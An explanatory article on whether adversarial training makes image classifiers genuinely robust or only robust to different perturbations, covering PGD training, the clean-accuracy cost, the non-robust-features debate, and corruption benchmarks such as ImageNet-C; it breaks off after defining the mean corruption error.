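# Does adversarial training make image classifiers more robust, or only robust to different things?

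## What is the dispute, and what does "robust" mean in it?

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "dog" or "truck" to pictures, withstand small changes to the pictures that are designed to cause errors. During training, an algorithm searches for the slight change to each image that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered image under its correct label. Researchers usually call the resulting model robust. In 2019, Justin Gilmer of Google and Dan Hendrycks, then at Berkeley, objected to that word in the online journal Distill, arguing that adversarially trained models are instead "biased towards different kinds of superficial statistics".

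Gilmer and Hendrycks used "superficial statistic" to mean a pattern that goes along with the label in the training images, and so helps the classifier, but has little to do with what makes a dog a dog. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) gave an example in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They trained and tested classifiers on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection in 1,000 categories, after filtering out everything but the finest detail. The classifiers still reached about 50% accuracy, though a person can make out almost nothing in the filtered pictures. Such a pattern is useful until noise, weather or compression disturbs it. Gilmer and Hendrycks argued that adversarial training only changes which patterns a model depends on, so that it copes better with fine-grained noise and worse with fog and low contrast. They wanted researchers to adopt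 harder and more varied tests and stop concentrating on tiny perturbations.

Their comment responded to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Ilyas and his co-authors had argued that such changes exploit patterns that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories. They altered each training picture almost invisibly until a standard classifier put it in a wrong category, then labelled it with that category, so the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new classifier trained on this set still got 63.3% of unaltered test images right when the researchers had chosen the wrong categories at random, and 43.7%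 when they had always replaced a given category with the same wrong one. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in August 2019 in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They fully agreed that perturbations below some small size are a very small subset of those a model should withstand, but said their result still held because it concerned the gap between the patterns people use and the patterns classifiers use. They argued that finding another family of useful but invisible patterns, such as the fine detail in the filtered photographs, would only strengthen their case. They rejected the suggestion that their hypothesis was already common knowledge, saying that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would not have. They also said they were not claiming that adversarial examples can never come from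 defects such as overfitting, or that the dataset alone is to blame. They did not respond to the charge that adversarial training exchanges one weakness for another. Experiments can test that charge, but their results are hard to interpret without knowing what the training does and which kind of robustness each experiment measures.

### How adversarial training works

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. A classifier is a function that turns this list into a label, and its output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. Training uses labelled images from a source called the training distribution, D. It also uses a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when the classifier assigns a low probability to the correct label y for image x.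 An algorithm adjusts θ to lower the average loss, one batch of images at a time. The classifier is then usually tested on new images from D, and the share it labels correctly is its clean accuracy. Nothing in this procedure controls what the classifier does with images that D would almost never produce.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation for why tiny changes can do so much harm. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds the results to get a score. An attacker who shifts every value by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of values, even though no value moves by more than ε. Deep networks are not linear,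 but they argued that these networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. They changed the output of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, on an ImageNet photograph with shifts about the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Whether a change counts as small depends on how its size is measured. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation δ is the largest change to any pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation radius ε is the largest norm the attacker may use, and the images within that radius form a "ball" around the original.

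A common choice for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1. On the original scale this is 8 levels, or about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. A value of 3 can go no lower than 0, since attacks clip their results to valid pixel values, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. All 3,072 values in an image may change at once, each up or down. If they all change by the full 8 levels, the total change has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 on the rescaled values. An ℓ2 ball of that radius also contains an image in which one value changes from 0 to 255 and the rest stay the same, which the ℓ∞ limit does not allow. A claim of adversarial robustness therefore means little unless it specifies a norm and a radius.

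Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training in a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

For each image, an attacker first picks the perturbation δ within the radius that maximizes the loss. Training then looks for the parameters that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. Ordinary training is the special case in which δ is always zero.

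Finding the exact worst perturbation for a deep network is computationally intractable in general, so Mądry and his co-authors approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Despite the name, the search climbs the loss. Each step applies the rule

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π stands for the projection back into the ball. With their CIFAR-10 settings, the red value of 120 might fare as follows.

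1. The search starts at a random point inside the ball, where the value happens to be 125.
2. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. It moves each value 2 levels in the harmful direction, so 125 becomes 127.
3. Another step in the same direction would give 129, which lies outside the permitted range. The projection returns the value to 128.
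4. After 7 steps the search stops, and the algorithm adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered image, still under its original label.

Each time an image recurs in training, the search starts again against the updated network. Goodfellow and his co-authors had already generated new examples throughout training, but with a single step of size ε. Mądry's group found that at larger radii a network could fit the narrow set of examples that one step produces and still have no resistance to PGD. To check PGD itself, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached were nearly the same every time, which suggests that other gradient-based searches would not do much better, although a rare and far worse perturbation could still exist.

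Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and an adversarial accuracy of 45.8% against a 20-step attack at radius 8/255. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an approximate attack can miss errors that a better one would find, so measured robustness tends to be too high. The 45.8% may therefore be an overestimate.

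### Three questions under one word

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, observed that the literature often used "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" interchangeably. The term "robustness" covers at least three separate questions.

In one sense, "robust" means worst-case accuracy, which is the share of test images the classifier labels correctly no matter which perturbation within a small radius ε an attacker chooses. The attacker knows the model and tailors the perturbation to it.

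Another concerns an average. Fog, blur, sensor noise and compression degrade pictures without regard to which classifier will process them. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

This is the probability that classifier f gives the right label y to a corrupted image c(x), averaged over a set of corruptions C, weighted by how often each occurs. A classifier can score well on this average and still fail on nearly every image under one rare corruption.

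The remaining question is how well the classifier does on new, unmodified photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) called the change to such photographs a natural distribution shift, as opposed to the synthetic kind that researchers make by editing existing images. Their tests included ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. The lighting, composition and objects differ from those in the original photographs in ways that no formula specifies. People label the old and new ImageNet photographs about equally well, so a classifier's lower score on the new ones is probably not because they are harder to recognize.

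Current work tends to report the three separately. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), for instance, reports accuracy across 15 types of corruption, on a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and under a 20-step PGD attack. It also combines them by attacking the corrupted and re-collected images.

A good result on one question does not imply a good result on another. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, described the first two questions in terms of the error set, which is all the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Adversarial robustness depends on the distance from a clean image to the nearest point in this set, and corruption robustness depends on how much of the corrupted distribution falls inside it. If an error region is a thin sliver right beside the image, random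 noise will almost never hit it, but an attacker will find it immediately. If a vast error region begins just beyond the radius the attacker is allowed to search, a corruption can still easily land in it.

Ford and his co-authors nonetheless thought distance and volume were closely related for random noise. For a linear classifier, the relation is exact. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ causes an error rate μ below one half, the nearest error lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 from the original. The networks they measured came close to this pattern, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also improved accuracy in noise. Ford and his co-authors also proved that, for a given error rate in noise, at least half of the noisy images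 must lie within the distance given by this formula of an error. But the theorem is about perturbing noisy images, while adversarial training perturbs clean ones, and the theorem doesn't cover fog. Even for noise, one adversarially trained classifier was an exception. Trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it became more resistant to small perturbations but no more accurate in noise.

Training at radius ε guarantees nothing outside the ball. Halving a picture's contrast around mid-grey takes a pixel value of 200 down to 164, a change of 36 levels, while the attacker in training could change each pixel by at most 8. Gilmer and colleagues noted that sliding a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any of these norms. They also tried an attack on Mądry's MNIST model that altered only background pixels and left every digit recognisable.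 The model's accuracy was 0% under this attack, compared with 89.3% under the strongest of Mądry's own attacks.

New photographs involve no perturbation to bound, so only experiments can show whether robustness to synthetic image changes carries over to them. Taori and his co-authors compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and often found little or no transfer from synthetic to natural robustness.

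### What would make a gain genuine

In this dispute, a gain in robustness is genuine if it extends to changes the training did not include. For example, if a network trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 8/255 did better on blur, snow and re-collected photographs, and no worse on anything else, there would be a strong case for calling it more robust. The gain is a substitution if the network improves on some changes but gets worse on others.

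Real results can be mixed. A network might become more accurate on several corruptions absent from its training and less accurate on two others, and an average over all the corruptions would show only the net change. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) objected that earlier comparisons had covered only a few specific perturbations, and the question remains open. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes a conventional trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, but also finds regimes in which adversarial perturbations improve accuracy under a shift in the data.

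Accuracy on ordinary images matters too. Gilmer and colleagues described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures and hopes the model will get one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack more likely to succeed. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, gave a different view in the same paper, arguing that the important factors are how often a system will face an attacker and how easily that attacker can find and repeat an error. In one of the paper's comparisons, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. On those terms, someone running a system under frequent attack could reasonably accept a substitution, but there would be much less reason to accept it for cameras mostly affected by bad weather.

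## Why does adversarial training cost accuracy on ordinary images?

An adversarially trained classifier usually makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures than a standard model of the same design. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured this drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their standard network had a clean accuracy of 92.2%. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 2/255 lowered this to 89.6%, radius 4/255 to 86.5%, and radius 8/255 to 79.6%. Making half of each training batch unaltered pictures raised clean accuracy at the largest radius to 84.7%, but lowered adversarial accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

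The loss is odd because adversarial training resembles data augmentation, which normally improves accuracy by adding altered copies of the training images, such as mirrored ones, under their correct labels. Tsipras and his co-authors found that adversarial training also improved accuracy on ordinary images when there were very few training images, most clearly on MNIST. As they added training images, the benefit shrank and then turned into a loss.

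The cause matters to the dispute that Gilmer and Hendrycks have with their opponents. A network might lose accuracy because it no longer uses patterns that worked well on ordinary images, which would fit the criticism that adversarial training swaps one set of patterns for another. Or it might have been trained on too few images to learn a harder task, in which case the lost accuracy is weak evidence of a swap.

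### A toy problem in which the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and his co-authors invented a classification task simple enough to analyse completely. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each equal to ηy plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on this average rather than the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

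An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier that uses this average is then right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature has a size of 1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

A cleverer classifier might be expected to combine the two sources and keep most of both advantages. Tsipras and his co-authors proved that none can. Write δ for the classifier's error rate on clean inputs (in the previous section δ was a perturbation). Let a be its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and b its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong, each averaged over the two labels. Then

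$$\delta = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would under the opposite label. Suppose an input has the label +1 and a correct strong feature. After the attack it looks just like a clean input with the label −1 and a wrong strong feature. The classifier calls such inputs −1 except when it makes an error, so it gets the attacked input right only with probability b. By the same reasoning, it gets an attacked input with a wrong strong feature right only with probability a. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

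$$p\,b + (1-p)\,a \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big[(1-p)\,b + p\,a\big] \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The inequality holds because p is at least one half. A classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ therefore has adversarial accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% adversarial accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. Raising clean accuracy from that classifier's 95% to 99% therefore lowers adversarial accuracy by at least 76 points. More data would not change this, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

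They also worked out what training does to a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier. Ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% adversarial accuracy. Adversarial training puts no weight on the weak features, and both clean and adversarial accuracy are p.

Extending the example beyond what Tsipras and his co-authors considered illustrates how the ranking of the two classifiers depends on the changes they face. If a change in the data sets the strong feature, x₁, to 0 in every input and leaves the weak features alone, the adversarially trained classifier has no useful information and is right half the time. The standard classifier, which uses the average of the weak features, is still right 99.9% of the time. Experiments are needed to show whether fog or low contrast affects photographs in the same way.

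### Looking for such features in photographs

The toy problem has weak, reversible features because its inventors put them there. Ilyas and colleagues, a group that includes Tsipras, looked for them in real image data. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two labels, +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its average product with the label is positive:

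$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robust if the product still has a positive average after an attacker has done the worst possible within the allowed set of perturbations Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the second condition for every positive γ. In the toy problem with the numbers above, an attack lowers the strong feature's score from 0.90 to 0.84, and lowers the score of the rescaled average of the weak features from 0.95 to −0.95.

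Nobody can list the features of a deep network in this way, so Ilyas and his co-authors edited the training data instead. In one experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. They first trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For each training image, say a picture of a cat, they recorded the activity in the network's last layer before the output. They then picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activity. They added the result to a new "robustified" training set under the label "cat". The new image should contain whatever the adversarially trained network responds to in the cat picture, and everything else in it comes from an unrelated picture.

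They trained a new network on these images without adversarial training and tested it on the ordinary test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | Adversarial accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
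| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard training, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard training, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images gave an ordinarily trained network substantial resistance to attack, and the control suggests that the editing procedure alone does not produce this resistance. Networks of other designs showed the same pattern, so the new images did not merely encode one network's parameters. But much of the resistance did not carry over to ordinary test images. Under attack at radius 0.25, the new network correctly classified 77% of the robustified training images, 62% of robustified test images, and 48% of ordinary test images. The drop comes partly from overfitting and partly from the difference between edited and natural images.

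Their other experiment used the mislabelled dataset described in the previous section, which carried category information only in nearly invisible perturbations. In the more informative of its two versions, every category took the name of the next one in the list, so the pictures labelled "frog" were all perturbed pictures of dogs. A new classifier that learned what a person sees in those pictures would call every dog in the test set a frog and would score close to zero on the correct labels. The classifier they trained gave the correct label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the pattern reversed, with 5.8% correct and 65.5% shifted.

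The effect was larger on a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad groups of animals. The classifier reached 64.4% accuracy with the fixed rule and 87.9% with random relabelling, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

These results suggest a simple explanation for the drop in accuracy. A network trained in the standard way uses non-robust features because they help it classify ordinary images. During adversarial training, relying on those features causes errors, so the network learns not to use them and loses whatever accuracy they added.

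### Bugs, leaks and shortcuts

Several researchers doubted that the perturbations carried useful features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that an attack pushing a picture towards "frog" might add a faint trace of a robust feature, such as a slightly greener background, and that a new classifier could learn from these traces. Goh estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy on the randomly relabelled data. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that leakage occurs there but replied that the fixed rule guards against it. Under that rule, the robust features in a picture all indicate its original category, and a small perturbation cannot change that.

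Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and built adversarial examples with no useful features. An attack normally moves an image towards the wrong category in whatever way works. Nakkiran's attack changed the image so that the target network got it wrong while ten other networks, trained separately for the same task, still got it right. With an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the attack fooled the target 98.6% of the time. Only 0.8% of these attacks also worked on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for the usual attack. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with the new perturbations. The resulting classifier learned what a person would see in the images, getting 2.5% of test images right and following the shifted labels 75.9% of the time.

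Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain nothing fragile. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But when Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 such images until it had memorised even the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training early prevented this.

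So overfitting can cause adversarial examples even when useful features play no part. Engstrom and his co-authors did not dispute this, but pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations fail to fool other networks. That fits their view that attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and his co-authors had found evidence of this: among five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled data were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

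When Nakkiran reran the original experiment with the usual attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the new classifier matched the correct labels on 23.7% of images and the shifted labels on 40.4%, so it relied more on what was visible than on the perturbations. With an ℓ2 attack, it matched the correct labels more often, at 33.2% against 27.3%. The preference for non-robust features that Ilyas and his co-authors reported therefore seems to depend on the details of the attack.

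Nakkiran's examples do little to explain the loss of clean accuracy, though. Removing a bug that doesn't help a network classify new images doesn't make it less accurate on them, and in the black-and-white problem the robust rule is also the most accurate one. If adversarial training only removed bugs of this kind, clean accuracy should stay the same or rise, so the observed loss needs another explanation.

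Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later challenged the word "useful" in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argued that a truly useful feature should help under many ways of learning, and that Ilyas and his co-authors had tested only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled images. Li and his co-authors added three methods that learn from images without labels: training a network to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a pair, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove noise. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 following Ilyas's procedure and trained a network on each version with each method. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by what the same method achieves on natural images.

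In the worst case across the four methods, the robust images kept 79% of the accuracy that natural images gave, and the non-robust images kept 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 categories, the non-robust images kept 64.5% under supervised learning but 14.1% under the noise-removal method, where the robust images kept 86.1%. Attacks transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks that had learned by different methods, even when their designs were identical. Li and his co-authors concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular learning method.

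This finding barely weakens the explanation for the drop in accuracy. The standard models in the comparison are supervised, so a shortcut that works for supervised learning is enough to raise their clean accuracy, and a model that loses the shortcut becomes less accurate. The finding matters more for judging how serious the drop is, because giving up the patterns seems like less of a sacrifice if they are shortcuts. The robust images' good results are also some evidence that adversarially trained networks don't depend on patterns just as superficial as the old ones. This evidence is limited because the training and test pictures came from the same collection, and a misleading pattern that runs through the whole collection, such as a typical background (a later section covers measurements of this), could help all four methods.

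Li and his co-authors also tested networks trained on robustified images against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than PGD alone. They used images made from a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and set the attack's ℓ∞ radius to 4/255. A supervised network trained on these images in the ordinary way had an adversarial accuracy of 3.5%, and one trained with the pairing method had 0.2%. Editing the data evidently can't replace adversarial training, at least against ℓ∞ attacks.

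### Too little data, or imperfect training

Tsipras and his co-authors thought the loss of accuracy might be inevitable because accuracy and robustness are different goals. One objection is that people recognise objects accurately and don't notice perturbations this small. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, treated this as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and his co-authors had anticipated the objection, pointing out that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore.

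In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images from different categories to test whether a classifier could be both accurate and robust. If two such images were nearly identical, no classifier could get both right and ignore small perturbations. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different categories are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so at least one pixel value differs by 54 of the 255 levels. The usual attacker may change each value by at most 8. Across four datasets, the smallest distances were at least three times the usual perturbation limit, after the researchers excluded a few duplicated or very noisy images.

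They then proved that such a gap is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If any two possible images from different categories are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the category of the nearest possible image. An image of a dog perturbed by less than r is still closer to a dog than to anything in another category, so this classifier makes no errors on either the original images or the perturbed ones. Yang and his co-authors concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic", and noted that the toy problem violates their condition because its Gaussian noise makes the two classes overlap.

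The proof is sound, but the measurements support it less firmly than they appear to, because the theorem concerns all possible images and the measurements cover only those in the datasets, as the paper acknowledges. In the toy problem, two random inputs almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, while the attacker may change each feature by only 0.06. A sample of ordinary size from the toy problem would therefore pass the distance test easily, even though the trade-off there is certain. The measurements rule out one simple reason for a trade-off, near-duplicate pictures with different labels, but they don't show whether fragile patterns carry information that robust ones lack.

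The evidence is stronger for the other half of the argument, that current training falls short of what is possible. In Yang's experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. The standard network's gap was only 6 points. Under attack, the adversarially trained network got about 93% of training images right and 43.5% of test images. It had learned to resist attacks on the images it had seen, but much of that resistance did not carry over to new ones.

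Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, recovered some of the lost accuracy. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised the clean accuracy of one robust training method from 92.4% to 95.2%, close to the standard network's 96.7%, and also improved adversarial accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training from 83.5% to 85.2%, but this was still more than 8 points below the standard network, and adversarial accuracy did not improve.

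Raghunathan and co-authors explained how correct extra data can make a classifier worse. In a simple example, a model predicts a number from three inputs. The true answer is the first input plus some multiple of the third, and the second is irrelevant. The training set has one example, in which only the third input is non-zero. A method that picks the smallest weights consistent with the data will get the third weight right and set the other two to 0. That is correct for the second weight, but the first should be 1.

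Suppose we now add a correctly labelled example in which the first two inputs are both 1. The first two weights must then add up to 1, and the smallest such weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight has improved, but the second, which had been correct, is now wrong. If the second input varies more than three times as much as the first in ordinary data (measured by variance), the new predictor has a larger average error than the old one. The extra example was accurate, but there was too little data to determine all three weights, and the smallest weights that fit the data were not the correct ones. With enough examples to determine all three, the problem would disappear.

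Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and standard training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. This seems to conflict with the finding of Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training starts to hurt accuracy as the training set grows. Both can be right, because the gap may first widen with more data and then close, as it does for small perturbations in a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues that Raghunathan's paper cites.

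Their remedy was robust self-training, a method that other researchers had introduced to improve adversarial accuracy. It has two steps.

1. Train a standard network on the labelled images and use it to label a large set of unlabelled ones.
2. Train a new network adversarially on both sets together, with a separate part of the loss for accuracy on the unaltered images.

They proved that in linear regression without noise, this procedure never increases the error on clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled pictures and a radius of 8/255, the procedure raised clean accuracy from 87.3% under plain adversarial training to 91.8%, and adversarial accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. For a fair comparison, the standard network also needs the extra pictures, which raised its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 96.4%. The gap in clean accuracy between the standard and adversarially trained networks therefore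 fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. Training against the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image gave a clean accuracy of 95.0%, slightly above the 94.6% of standard training, so training for a worst case doesn't have to lower accuracy. The loss at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 has to do with what those perturbations can erase.

The data-based and feature-based explanations are compatible. Ilyas and his co-authors described a problem in which non-robust features mislead ordinary training, but adversarial training finds a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Giving up fragile patterns lowers accuracy as long as the network has nothing equally good to replace them with, and more data can supply replacements if robust ones exist. Results on CIFAR-10 indicate that robust replacements can recover much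 of the lost accuracy, but nobody has shown that they can recover all of it.

### How large the gap is now

An adversarially trained model is less accurate on ordinary images than a standard model, and its accuracy drops further on adversarial images. Both gaps have shrunk since 2017, and the second is now much larger than the first.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table from about 2024. The top model had a clean accuracy of 93.27% and an adversarial accuracy of 71.07%, a difference of about 22 points. The runner-up scored 93.25% and 70.69%. For Mądry's 2017 network, the difference was more than 41 points, even against a weaker attack.

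The leading model's clean accuracy is only about 2 points below the 95.2% of Raghunathan's standard network, but this gap understates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. Both leading models are very large and were trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. A standard model with the same resources would probably score above 95.2%, since Raghunathan's did when trained with far fewer extra images.

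Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, traced part of the trade-off to images that a network only barely classifies correctly. They identified the CIFAR-10 training images whose predicted class an attack with a tenth of the usual radius could change, and reduced the perturbations for those images during training. Adversarial accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy rose when they kept a small perturbation instead of removing it. Reducing the perturbations for the remaining images badly damaged adversarial accuracy. So in the small network they tested, some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training could be recovered with almost no loss of resistance to attack.

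## How do ImageNet-C and similar benchmarks measure robustness to corruption?

The claim that adversarial training trades one weakness for another rests mainly on tests with corrupted images. Most of these tests use ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019, or a version of it for smaller images. Earlier studies usually tested a few corruptions that the researchers chose themselves, such as noise and blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed and varied set so that researchers could not change the criteria for success or report only the tests their method passed.

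### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which classifiers do not train on. This produces 3.75 million pictures. The types fall into four groups, and each group has one extra corruption for use during development.

| Group | Corruptions in the benchmark | Extra corruption |
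|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of the corruption types imitate faults in real pictures. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, and impulse noise scatters wrongly coloured pixels, as bit errors do. Zoom blur imitates the blur caused by a camera moving quickly towards an object. Where possible, the program adds some randomness, so each picture gets a different fog pattern, for example. The mildest versions are barely noticeable, while the most severe can make a picture very hard to recognise.

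Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, and to say so clearly if they did. They allowed training with cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise. Researchers who need corrupted images to tune a method can use the four extra types instead. Adversarial training complies with this rule because its perturbations are not among the 15.

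*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) shows why a network should not be trained on the corruptions used to test it. The network they studied could learn almost any corruption it saw, but this hardly helped it with new ones. They devised 31 corruptions for the handwritten digits of MNIST, on which a standard network averaged 90.4% accuracy. When they trained the network further on 30 of the corruptions and tested it on the one left out, average accuracy rose only to 91.7%. When they trained it on all 31, accuracy reached 98.0%.

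For their MNIST-C benchmark, Mu and Gilmer kept 15 of the 31 corruptions. They wanted corruptions that cause errors, leave the digit legible, could plausibly occur, and differ from one another. Seven are adapted from ImageNet-C, including fog and motion blur. Others, such as rotation, shearing and a zigzag line drawn across the digit, suit handwriting better.

Hendrycks and Dietterich released CIFAR-10-C along with ImageNet-C. It applies their corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. Two CIFAR-10-C scores may not cover the same corruptions. Ford and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both averaged over 15 types, but they replaced Gaussian noise and frost with speckle noise and Gaussian blur from the extra set.

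### From error rates to one score

A classifier tested on ImageNet-C has 75 error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not simply average them, because some corruptions are much harder than others. They compared each classifier with AlexNet, an early deep network. Let E_c(f) be the average error rate of classifier f on corruption c over the five severities. The corruption error, or CE, of f is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=\frac{E_c(f)}{E_c(\mathrm{AlexNet})}$$

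and the mean corruption error is its average over the 15 types:

$$\mathrm{mCE}(f)=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c(f)$$

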